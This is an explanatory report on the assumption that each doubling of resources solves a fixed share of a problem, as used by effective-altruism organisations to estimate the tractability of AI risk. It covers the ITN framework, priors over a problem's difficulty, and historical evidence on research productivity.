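# The assumption of logarithmic returns in estimates of how tractable AI risk is

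## What does it mean that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem?

Under the assumption of logarithmic returns, each doubling of the resources going to a problem solves the same share of it. If increasing funding from $100 million to $200 million a year solves 10% of a problem, then going from $200 million to $400 million solves another 10%, and so does going from $400 million to $800 million. Each step costs twice as much as the last, so an extra dollar achieves less as the total grows. Researchers often rely on this assumption to judge which of the world's problems most deserve more money or staff. Many estimates of the value of work on AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe as grave as human extinction, also depend on it.

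The assumption belongs to a framework that splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors. Scale is the good done by solving the whole problem. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra unit of resources raises the total, so it is the inverse of current spending. Tractability, written k, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve. Some writers use "importance" for scale and "uncrowdedness" for neglectedness, and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses "solvability" for tractability.

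### From a checklist to a formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *ITN framework*. He was working on GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* (GiveWell, 2013) described short investigations, some of about 20 hours, in which staff asked what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. They were looking for causes with a strong combination of significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy". GiveWell expected the answers to involve judgement calls. It didn't specify units for the three qualities or a rule for trading one against another.

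The formula came from separate work by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at the University of Oxford. He wanted to know what research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) compares spending a dollar on research now with spending it a year later. Spending it now adds a small chance of having the solution a year sooner. Cotton-Barratt assumed that this chance is k/z, where k is a constant and z is the total resources invested so far. Multiplying it by B, the benefit of having the solution this year instead of next, gives kB/z. He matched these terms to the existing checklist, with B corresponding to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability.

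He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the match as some evidence that the model was robust. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the term 1/z came from his assumption about the chance of success, which he had argued for in an earlier essay, and not from comparing research now with research later. The later essay did add a way to quantify tractability, which had been the hardest factor to pin down. His constant measures progress per unit of the natural logarithm of resources, so multiplying it by ln 2, about 0.69, gives the fraction per doubling. One of his illustrative values, 1/15, comes to 4.6% per doubling (own calculation).

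In a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt set out the framework as a product of three ratios. 80,000 Hours was by then publishing its own quantitative version, but still scored solvability qualitatively. In February 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) redefined solvability as the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve. All three factors then had units, which cancel when the factors are multiplied.

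### An identity, and a claim about the curve

The three ratios are as follows, with invented figures for a problem that receives $100 million a year.

| Factor | Ratio | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | 10 units of good for each 1% solved |
| Tractability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.14% solved for each 1% increase |
| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars | 1% increase for each extra $1 million |

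In the product, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so both cancel. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which here is 10 × 0.14 × 1 = 1.4 units of good for the next $1 million.

Cotton-Barratt called this factorisation "mathematically trivial" because he had only inserted terms that cancel each other into the value of a little extra work. He argued that the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. The middle term, which economists call an elasticity, measures how much progress follows from a given proportional increase in work. The last term reduces to one over the total amount of work.

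Because the formula is an identity, it holds at the present margin whatever the shape of the returns curve. The next dollar can therefore have the same value in different problems even if later dollars don't. The three problems in the table below each start at $100 million a year, and the first extra 1% of resources solves about 0.14% of each (own calculation).

| What happens to the value of an extra dollar as resources double | Solved by going from $100m to $200m | Solved by going from $200m to $400m |
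|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 14.4% | 28.9% |
| It halves | 10% | 10% |
| It falls to a quarter | 7.2% | 3.6% |

The three-factor product correctly gives 1.4 units of good per extra $1 million at the start of every row, but only the middle row shows logarithmic returns. Assuming logarithmic returns therefore adds the claim that k stays the same as resources grow, and the cancelling of units doesn't support that claim.

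The basic formulas follow from that claim in two steps. Let R0 be the resources at the starting point and R the resources at some later point. The number of doublings between them is log2(R/R0), and each doubling adds k, so

total progress = k × log2(R/R0).

Marginal value, the progress bought by one more unit of resources, is the slope of that curve:

marginal value = k / (R ln 2).

Because k and ln 2 are constants, marginal value is inversely proportional to R. When a problem has ten times the resources, an extra dollar makes a tenth as much progress. If k is 10%, an extra $1 million solves about 0.14% of a problem that already receives $100 million, and about 0.014% of one that receives $1 billion.

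The identity is about the next dollar, whereas 80,000 Hours's definition of k covers a whole doubling of resources. Dividing k by R gives the average progress per dollar over the coming doubling. Under logarithmic returns, the first dollar of that doubling produces 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times as much progress as the average dollar (own calculation). Rough estimates can ignore this difference because the other inputs are uncertain by far more.

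The curve also cannot hold everywhere. Tracing it back to zero resources would take infinitely many halvings, so it cannot sensibly describe the effect of the first dollar spent on an untouched problem. 80,000 Hours avoids this difficulty in practice by assuming that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. At the other end, progress stops at 100%. Constant k can therefore only describe a stretch of the curve between these ends, and any particular estimate depends on whether that stretch is long enough.

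Much of the everyday use of neglectedness depends on the claim about the curve, not just the identity. If spending on a problem rises tenfold, its neglectedness falls to a tenth. If k stays the same, the value of an extra dollar also falls to a tenth, which is a strong reason not to add more money. If returns are linear instead, tractability rises tenfold and cancels the fall in neglectedness. Someone who knows only that a problem has become more crowded can therefore conclude nothing about the value of the next dollar without some view of how tractability changes as spending grows.

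Comparing different problems requires a further assumption. 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, gives the rule that if two problems are similar in scale but one receives ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. A note explains that doubling investment costs $1 billion for a problem that receives $1 billion a year and $10 billion for one that receives $10 billion, yet both doublings solve the same proportion of the problem, for example 10%. This assumes that k is constant along each curve and also that it is equal across the two problems, which does not follow from the first assumption.

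This dependence explains why the wiki entry *ITN framework* says the three-factor version remains appropriate where returns diminish, especially where they diminish logarithmically. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed a framework that also covers constant and increasing returns, replacing neglectedness with a factor they call leverage. The older version's arithmetic still works under constant or increasing returns, but neglectedness is no longer informative by itself.

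80,000 Hours, one of the framework's main users, sets out the full method in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. There it takes diminishing returns to be the usual case, on grounds of both theory and evidence, and adds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". It is a little more guarded in its careers guide, where it treats diminishing returns as well supported but the exact shape of the curve as harder to know. Logarithmic returns seem "most plausible" to it, but it allows that returns might diminish even faster, or slightly slower.

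Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two kinds of argument for logarithmic returns in an overview of his essays on the subject. One set of models concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty, such as fusion power. A separate "law of logarithmic returns" concerns resources going into a whole field, and he considers it an often reasonable first approximation. AI risk might resemble either case, and an argument for one does not automatically apply to the other.

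### How 80,000 Hours turns the factors into scores

Scale, neglectedness and solvability can each differ between problems by thousands of times or more. For example, 80,000 Hours says global health receives about $300 billion a year, while efforts to tackle factory farming receive under $100 million. To keep such numbers manageable, it scores each factor so that two extra points mean a tenfold difference. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The gap in neglectedness between factory farming and global health is at least 3,000-fold, which comes to about seven points (own calculation).

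The logarithm in the scoring is a convenient way to write large ratios, as in the Richter scale for earthquakes. It is unrelated to logarithmic returns and would work equally well if every problem had linear returns.

The solvability rubric runs from 0 to 8. The two right-hand columns below are this report's own calculations of what each score would imply if k stayed constant until the problem was solved.

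| Solvability score | Share solved by doubling direct effort (k) | Doublings needed to solve the whole problem | Growth in resources that this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 | 10% | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 4 | 1% | 100 | about 10^30 times |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 10^301 times |
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 10^3010 times |

At a score of 4 or below, no feasible increase in resources would solve the whole problem if returns stayed logarithmic. These scores make sense as descriptions of what the next doubling or two would achieve, not as forecasts that enough spending will solve the problem.

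The scores can be converted back into an estimate. Suppose solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 1% (scale 14), 100 people work on it full time (neglectedness 8), and doubling the effort would solve 10% of it (solvability 6). The scores total 28. One more person raises the effort by 1% and so solves about 0.1% of the problem (1% of 10%). That lowers the risk of extinction by 0.001%, the figure 80,000 Hours gives for a total of 28. Using the exact slope of the logarithmic curve would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.44, which adds about a third of a point to the total score.

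A difference of a third of a point is well inside the margin of error. 80,000 Hours considers a difference of 3 points or less between two problems a close call, and is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least 4 points, which is a factor of 100. Some of its scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but it does not believe the true differences are that large. It also says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because scoring it means anticipating the future. Cost-effectiveness data from past programmes can guide the score in some areas, such as parts of global health, but when a solution needs new techniques, the score is usually a judgement call, ideally informed by a survey of experts.

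The answer also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. A narrow problem chosen because it is promising will tend to outscore a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" even though malaria is part of global health. A value of k therefore means little unless the reader knows which problem it is a percentage of. Scale, spending and the share solved must all refer to the same problem. For instance, a figure for the tractability of AI risk as a whole cannot safely be combined with a figure for spending on one branch of technical research.

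### Share of the problem, or share of what remains

Even with the boundaries fixed, the definition has two readings, and 80,000 Hours uses both on the same page. When it introduces the factors, it asks what fraction "of the problem" a doubling of resources would solve. In the detailed section on solvability, it asks what fraction "of the remaining problem" a doubling of direct effort (work aimed at the problem itself) would solve. The rubric's heading uses the first wording again and refers to the problem as defined under scale.

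Whether each doubling solves a share k of the whole problem or of what remains makes no difference for the next doubling, provided that "the problem" means whatever is unsolved today. It does matter over several doublings. If k is a share of the whole problem, n doublings solve n × k. If k is a share of what remains, each doubling leaves a fraction 1 − k of the remainder unsolved, so n doublings solve 1 − (1 − k)^n. The results are as follows (own calculation).

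| Doublings | Growth in resources | k = 10%, share of the whole | k = 10%, share of the remainder | k = 1%, share of the whole | k = 1%, share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8 times | 30% | 27% | 3% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 32 times | 50% | 41% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 100% | 65% | 10% | 9.6% |

If each doubling solves 1% of a problem, it hardly matters whether that means 1% of the original problem or 1% of what remains, even for a thousandfold increase in resources (about ten doublings). At 10% per doubling, the same increase solves the entire problem on the first reading but leaves about a third of it on the second. Either reading works for estimating what one more researcher or grant would achieve, but anyone estimating what a very large budget would achieve has to choose between them.

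Strictly, only the share-of-the-whole reading gives logarithmic returns, and only that reading fits the careers guide, where 80,000 Hours explains that under a logarithmic relationship each doubling creates the same amount of progress. If k is a share of the remainder, each doubling solves a little less of the problem than the last, and marginal value falls somewhat faster than 1/R. With k at 10%, the value of an extra dollar after ten doublings is about 1/2,900 of its starting level, compared with 1/1,024 on the logarithmic curve (own calculation).

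For problems like AI risk, the share solved is often a probability rather than a visible amount of finished work. 80,000 Hours scores by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving all of a problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. On the first reading, each doubling therefore adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success as judged today. On the second, each doubling has a 10% chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones have failed. The first reading follows from assigning equal probability to every doubling of the problem's difficulty within some range. The second follows from assuming that difficulty has a Pareto distribution, a power law with no upper limit.

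## Why would one problem of unknown difficulty give logarithmic returns?

Some problems produce no benefit until someone solves them. For example, a proof with a missing step doesn't establish its theorem, however much work went into the other steps. The true returns curve for such a problem is a single jump from no success to complete success. Cotton-Barratt argued in 2014 that returns on these problems can still be logarithmic, provided nobody knows where the jump comes. His claim is about ex ante returns, which are the returns people expect before they know the difficulty. Ex post returns, which are the returns that actually occur, still follow the jump.

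### From a hidden threshold to a smooth curve

The argument assumes that the problem is completely solved once total resources reach a difficulty threshold, D, and not solved at all before that. This is a simplification, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, because some resources are more useful than others and researchers can get lucky.

He then supposes that nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. He had in mind one-off questions with no close precedent, such as how to build an economic fusion reactor or how to write down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but anyone can estimate the cost fairly well. As a rough test, he counts a person as deeply ignorant of D if, for every figure X, they put at most 30% probability (an adjustable threshold) on D lying between X and 10X.

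The next premise is about the shape of the person's probability distribution over difficulty, plotted on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same width. Great uncertainty should make the curve smooth, and the curve must be wide if no tenfold range holds much of the probability. It will probably have a single peak, unless the person has several distinct ideas about how the problem might be solved.

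Finally, Cotton-Barratt replaces the smooth curve with a flat-topped box, the log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of difficulty within a stated range the same probability. He concedes that the box is never exactly right, but judges that it is not wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range of his example.

One way to check that judgement is to assume that the problem's difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the curve only just passes the 30% test, the chance of success per doubling of resources peaks at about 9%. It stays above half that value for a 34-fold change in resources in either direction, and falls to about 1% after a 400-fold change (own calculation). The approximation therefore holds over a roughly thousandfold range of resources around the most likely difficulty, and becomes poor outside it.

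The formula follows from the shape of the box. Let x be the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. The chance of success by the time total resources reach z is the fraction of the box that lies below z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Doubling z adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to this chance, whatever z was. So k is one divided by the number of doublings between x and y.

Suppose the box is flat and D lies between $1 million and $1 trillion. That range contains about 20 doublings, so each has about a 5% chance of containing the solution, and spending $1 billion gives an even chance of success (own calculation). The 30% test also limits k to about 9%, because if no tenfold range in a flat box holds more than 30%, no doubling can hold more than about 9%. Someone who puts k at 10% before any work has begun claims to know slightly more about the difficulty than the test allows.

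### What a single best guess leaves out

Because k depends on the width of the range, replacing the range with one number can badly distort an estimate. Suppose others will spend $1 billion on the problem above, a new programme would add another $1 billion, and a planner's best guess is that the solution costs $1.5 billion. If the planner treats that guess as a fact, the programme gets credit for the entire value of the solution, because the others' $1 billion would not be enough.

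Under the log-uniform prior, there is a 50% chance that the first $1 billion is enough and a 45% chance that even $2 billion is too little, so the programme has only a 5% chance of making the difference. The planner has overstated its value by a factor of 20 (own calculation). People who think the world is one big push away from solving AI alignment could be making the same mistake, unless they know the difficulty to within a factor of about two.

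A point estimate can also make work look worse than it is. If the best guess were $10 billion, the planner would reject the programme, although it would have a 5% chance of making the difference. It isn't obvious which number should be the best guess. The median difficulty in this example is $1 billion, but the mean is about $72 billion because the hardest cases dominate the average (own calculation). A planner who budgets by the mean would consider $1 billion hopeless, even though it has an even chance of being enough.

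These figures are the chances of solving the problem with a given amount of spending. If others would eventually solve it anyway, the benefit of extra work is often an earlier solution, unless a deadline makes a late solution useless.

### Failure raises the chance that the next doubling succeeds

The calculation so far applies to someone who judges every step in advance. But most people deciding whether to fund a problem already know that past spending has failed to solve it. If they would have recognised a solution, they can rule out every difficulty below z, the amount already spent.

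Before any work, the chance that a particular extra dollar at z solves the problem is 1 / (z ln(y/x)). The chance that the problem is still unsolved at z is ln(y/z) / ln(y/x). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

chance of success from the next dollar, after failure up to z = 1 / (z ln(y/z)).

In the example, spending $1 billion without success rules out half of the doublings in the range. About ten remain, so the next one has a 10% chance of success instead of 5%. An extra $1 million then has about a 0.014% chance of success, twice the chance estimated before any money was spent (own calculation).

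So even under the log-uniform prior, k is not constant for someone who keeps learning from failure, and this affects comparisons between problems. Suppose two unsolved problems both started with the range from $1 million to $1 trillion, and one has received $10 million and the other $1 billion. The first is 100 times more neglected, but an extra dollar is only 60 times as likely to solve it, because k has reached 10% for the second problem and only 6% for the first (own calculation).

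The rise in k depends entirely on trusting the upper limit, y. After $500 billion without success, the formula puts the chance of success in the last doubling, to $1 trillion, at 100%. Most people would instead conclude that their upper limit had been too low. An error in y has a limited effect on k while spending is still far below y. After $1 billion has been spent without success, raising y from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion cuts k from 10% to 5% (own calculation). The lower limit, x, no longer appears in the formula.

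### The Pareto model

A Pareto distribution needs no upper limit. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had already proposed one for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They applied it to the time until researchers have a clear idea of how much more progress is needed to reach AGI. Cotton-Barratt applied the same distribution to resources.

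Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that the difficulty exceeds z is (x/z)^α, where α determines how quickly this chance falls as z grows. Each doubling of z multiplies the chance that the problem remains unsolved by 2^−α, so each doubling has the same chance, 1 − 2^−α, of solving a problem that is still unsolved. If spending z has not solved the problem, the next dollar has a chance α/z of solving it.

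That is very close to the log-uniform result, with α replacing 1/ln(y/z). At $1 billion in the example, 1/ln(y/z) is 0.145, and a Pareto distribution with that α gives the next doubling a 9.5% chance of solving the problem instead of 10% (own calculation). The difference is too small to matter when choosing where to send one more grant. Cotton-Barratt suggests that the limits of a box may be easier to estimate than α, because they are closer to terms people naturally understand.

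The models' predictions differ more over larger increases in spending. The table shows the chance that the next doubling of spending solves the problem, with both models set to start at 5% (own calculation). The "in advance" columns give the chance as judged before any work, and the "after failure" columns assume that all spending so far has failed.

| Spending so far | Log-uniform, in advance | Log-uniform, after failure | Pareto, in advance | Pareto, after failure |
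|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 10% | 3.0% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 5% | 30% | 2.1% | 5% |
| $500 billion | 5% | 100% | 1.9% | 5% |

The log-uniform prior keeps k constant only for someone judging in advance, and the Pareto distribution keeps it constant only for someone who updates on each failure.

### Why this prior and not another?

Not knowing the order of magnitude of a problem's cost rules out some priors. For example, a uniform prior over costs from $1 million to $1 trillion would give linear returns, but it would put 90% of the probability above $100 billion (own calculation). Someone who held that prior would be claiming to know that the problem is very expensive.

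The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave a more formal reason for the log-uniform prior, and *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) applies it to how long things last. If a person knows nothing about the scale of a duration T, multiplying every duration by the same factor should leave that person's beliefs unchanged. Only a probability density proportional to 1/T, which is flat on a logarithmic scale, has this property, and the same reasoning applies when T is a number of dollars instead of a duration.

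However, a density of 1/T with no upper limit has an infinite total, even after failure has ruled out the low values. It therefore gives no usable chance of success in the next doubling until someone sets an upper limit y, and a person who knows nothing about the problem's difficulty has no basis for choosing one.

Caves also examines the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's rule for predicting how much longer something will last from its present age alone. The rule corresponds to a density proportional to 1/T², which becomes a Pareto distribution with α = 1 once the present age is known. Caves finds that it suits someone who sees a process under way and can identify no natural time scale in its past or future. For research spending, α = 1 gives the next doubling a 50% chance of success, five times the figure in the log-uniform example (own calculation).

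Under both of these plausible ways of describing ignorance, the value of an extra dollar is roughly inversely proportional to total spending, but they give very different values of k. The argument from ignorance therefore supports the shape of the curve much better than it supports any particular value of k. Caves insists that people should judge case by case whether a scale-free prior is appropriate. Where a natural scale exists, ignoring it produces absurd results. Gott's rule, for example, gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

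Not knowing the problem's difficulty matters more than the threshold. Suppose instead that every dollar has the same small chance of solving the problem, but nobody knows how small. Each dollar spent without success is then evidence that the chance is low. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that this kind of uncertainty is enough to make things that have lasted longer likely to last longer still, even when each one's risk of ending is constant.

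A gamma distribution is a standard way to express uncertainty about the chance that each dollar of research solves the problem. After z dollars have been spent without success, the expected chance from the next dollar is α/(b + z), where b is a constant that determines the starting chance. Once z is much larger than b, this is approximately the Pareto result (own calculation), which supports Cotton-Barratt's expectation that allowing for luck would not change the picture much. If people knew the chance per dollar exactly, they would learn nothing from past failures, and the next dollar would be as promising as the first.

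Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* forecasts AGI with a closely related family, the beta-geometric distributions. In these distributions, the chance of success per attempt is unknown, and the expected chance falls with each failure. A constant like b lets a forecaster start with a low chance of early success, which a plain Pareto distribution does not allow. The forecast accounts for the time, researchers and computing power that have gone into AI research, and for the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

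Data on solved problems could in principle be used to choose between these priors. Mathematical conjectures suit this purpose because each is either settled or open. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 settled and 84 open. A constant 1% chance of resolution each year approximately described most of them. Three other families of distribution fitted about as well, and Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data to tell them apart. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the research group AI Impacts, also used conjectures from Wikipedia and estimated a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance each year.

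A constant chance per year of solving a conjecture is compatible with falling returns to effort, because the number of mathematicians has grown and each year therefore brings more effort. If effort grows by 2% a year, the total effort spent on an old conjecture doubles about every 35 years. A 1% annual chance then becomes roughly a 29% chance per doubling, which is the Pareto pattern with α = 0.5. If effort grows by 5% a year, the chance per doubling is 13% (own calculation). Hisano and Sornette used world population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, and thought this probably understated the growth.

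The sample is also biased, because people tend to remember conjectures that went unproven for a long time. Many that were resolved within a few years or decades are probably missing. The record is compatible with a Pareto model over a wide range of k, but it does not establish that the model is right.

### Known bounds and impossible problems

Cotton-Barratt names two situations in which people can be very uncertain about a problem and still not expect logarithmic returns throughout. One is when the problem has a large, predictable component. Suppose the problem in the example also requires $1 billion of routine work. Spending less than $1 billion cannot solve it. Doubling spending from $1 billion to $2 billion raises the chance of success from zero to 50%, because the uncertain part has an even chance of costing less than $1 billion. The next doubling adds 8 percentage points and the one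 after that adds 6, so returns are roughly logarithmic only well above $1 billion (own calculation).

The other situation is a problem that has a slow but reliable solution and may also have a quicker one. If the reliable method costs $100 billion, all the probability previously assigned to higher costs moves to that figure. The chance that the doubling from $50 billion to $100 billion solves the problem then rises from 5% to 22% (own calculation). In both situations, an estimate of k from one part of the curve would be badly wrong near the known bound.

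People can also often see that success is not close. Cotton-Barratt's example is fusion, where an extra $100 today has almost no chance of producing the solution today, whatever the formula implies. He does not think this undermines the approach, because decisions depend on the overall difference the extra resources make, and the stretch with little chance of success affects that difference much less.

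The possibility that the problem has no solution is more damaging, because under both the box and the Pareto distribution, enough resources will eventually solve it. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses a similar situation, in which a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

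The doublings in the log-uniform model work like the drawers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no amount of money would solve the problem. The first doubling then has a 2.5% chance of success. After $1 billion without success, the next doubling has a 3.3% chance, compared with 10% if the problem were certain to be solvable. Even after $500 billion, the chance is only 4.8% (own calculation). Each failure leaves fewer doublings in which success could come, which raises the next one's chance, but it also makes the problem more likely to be impossible, which offsets most of that rise. Serious doubt about whether a problem is solvable therefore lowers k and, in this example, makes it much steadier as failures accumulate.

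### When partial progress has value

Everything above assumes that an unfinished solution is worth nothing. Many problems break into parts, but Cotton-Barratt warns that one part may contain nearly all the difficulty, so that completing the others makes little progress toward a solution.

The effect on the curve depends on whether the parts are useful separately. Suppose a solution needs two parts, each of which gets half the money and has its own independent box of 20 doublings. The chance of finishing both is the product of the separate chances, so the first doubling adds 0.25 percentage points to it and the last adds 9.75 (own calculation). In this case k rises even when judged in advance, so returns are not logarithmic.

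If each part has value without the other, their expected values add up. The sum of their logarithmic curves is also logarithmic wherever the ranges of difficulty overlap, provided each part keeps a fixed share of the resources. Each part can then have its own hidden threshold, rather than the whole problem having one. A research field can be divided much further, into many separate questions.

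## Why would a whole field give logarithmic returns, and does the record fit?

A field such as cancer research contains many separate questions, some much easier than others. As the field grows, researchers answer the easy questions and move on to harder ones. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this familiar idea more exact by arguing that, in an area with many dissimilar, one-off problems, each doubling of total resources adds about the same benefit, over a reasonable range. The area could be a research field, a programme of lobbying for related policies or a run of innovations in one industry. He calls this pattern a "law" only in the loose sense of Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

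For a single problem of unknown difficulty, only the expected returns were logarithmic. In a field with enough problems, each success is small compared with the total, so the actual (ex post) returns should be roughly logarithmic too.

### Why each doubling buys the same benefit

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of a field's problems range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average neither more nor less valuable than easier ones, and that no problem is worth vastly more than the next most valuable. Without the last assumption, solving a single problem could make the whole field's progress jump.

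Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Researchers know how hard each problem is but not how valuable, so they start with the easiest. The three groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion in total, but the average benefit per problem is the same in each. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys roughly the same amount of progress.

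The example shows why the second assumption matters. If problems ten times as hard were typically twice as valuable, each tenfold increase would produce twice as much benefit as the last, and k would rise. k would fall if the simplest breakthroughs were the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes the case.

Researchers who also know the benefits would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar, then accept lower ratios as those run out. Halving the lowest ratio they accept lets them take on problems twice as hard at every level of benefit. This roughly doubles total spending and adds the problems in the next doubling of difficulty at each level. Returns are again logarithmic (own calculation), provided benefits vary less widely than difficulties. Otherwise, researchers run out of problems at one level of benefit before starting on another.

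### Working on every problem at once

Researchers who know nothing about the problems might divide their resources equally among the unsolved ones. They would still solve the easiest first, but work on the harder problems would accumulate in the meantime.

Cotton-Barratt tried this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of resources, and each one after that takes 5% more than the one before. The hardest takes about 125 units, and all 100 take about 2,610 (own calculation; his total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem). The table compares the two orders of work. Because the benefits are equal, starting with the best ratio is the same as starting with the easiest problem.

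| Total resources | Solved, easiest first | Solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 21 |
| 500 | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

The counts for 1,000 and 2,000 units in parallel are Cotton-Barratt's, and the rest are this report's own calculations. When researchers start with the easiest problems, each doubling of resources solves 13 or 14 more. When they work on all the problems in parallel, successive doublings solve 17, 20 and 23 more, so returns diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns would. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, marginal value falls by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. The next problem is about three times as hard at 2,000 units, but only 19 problems share the resources instead of 42 (own calculation).

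With 200 problems that follow the same pattern, marginal value falls by a factor of 1.9. Even after 2,000 units, researchers have solved only about a quarter of this longer list, so the number of problems the resources are spread over has hardly changed.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that the distortion matters much in practice. He points out that in most fields, more work leads people to study more questions, not fewer. A closed project such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics might be an exception.

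The law is less reliable at the beginning and end of a field's life. In the easiest-first version, going from 10 to 20 units solves only six more problems, because the first few all take about the same resources and returns are still close to linear (own calculation). Late in its life, the field runs out of problems.

### Steady progress from growing budgets

The law can be tested in a field whose resources grow exponentially. Those resources double at regular intervals, and each doubling adds the same amount of progress, so progress should be linear over time.

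Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with medical research. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in investment adds about 0.6 months. At that rate, investment doubles about every 23 years, and each doubling adds about 14 months (own calculation).

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the opposite direction in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries came at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. He suggested that the limits of scientific instruments might explain the pattern, but this applies only to some fields.

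Cotton-Barratt reached the law from theory before he knew of Rescher's work, which gives the law some independent support. But he found Rescher's work by searching for logarithmic returns, and such a search is likely to favour cases that fit. Steady output from growing budgets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a field that progressed at the same pace whatever its budget would leave the same record.

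Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the idea by comparing the number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the number of first-rate contributors in each discipline. The results supported Rescher except in the early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. Under a square-root law, if a field of 100 people had 10 first-rate contributors, a field of 200 would have about 14 and a field of 400 would have 20. Each doubling of the field would add 41% more first-rate contributors than the previous doubling added.

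Even in the mature phases, the relationship fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science moves in cycles. Cotton-Barratt cautions that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor proxy for progress. If historians reserve that label for a few people in each generation, the number will rise slowly however much the field achieves.

Experience curves are a different kind of evidence. In many industries, each doubling of production cuts the cost of a product by a fixed percentage. Cotton-Barratt shows that logarithmic returns would produce this pattern under two further assumptions. The effort put into learning to cut costs must be proportional to production, and the effects of separate breakthroughs must multiply, so two ideas that each halve the cost would together cut it to a quarter.

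The second assumption determines what counts as equal progress. Suppose a product costs $100 and each doubling of production cuts its cost by 20%. The cost falls to $80, then $64, then about $51. Every doubling achieves the same progress in percentage terms. But the dollars saved per item shrink from $20 to $16 to about $13, while the number of extra items $1,000 will buy grows from 2.5 to 3.1 to 3.9 (own calculation). The same record therefore shows logarithmic, faster-diminishing or slower-diminishing returns, depending on the unit.

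### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

The most detailed evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). For each of several areas, the paper divides the yearly output of research by the effective number of researchers and calls the result research productivity. It usually estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

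They measured output as a percentage growth rate for chips, crops and the whole economy. For drugs they counted new approvals, and for diseases they estimated years of life saved. They had no direct figures for research effort on each disease, so they counted scientific publications about it.

If returns are logarithmic and effort grows exponentially, research productivity should halve each time effort doubles. As a test, the last column below gives the average fall in productivity per doubling of effort (own calculation from Bloom and colleagues' figures). The crop figures cover only research on the seeds themselves.

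| Area and period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Fall per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times | 18 times | 50% |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23 times | 52 times | 58% |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23 times | 19 times | 47% |
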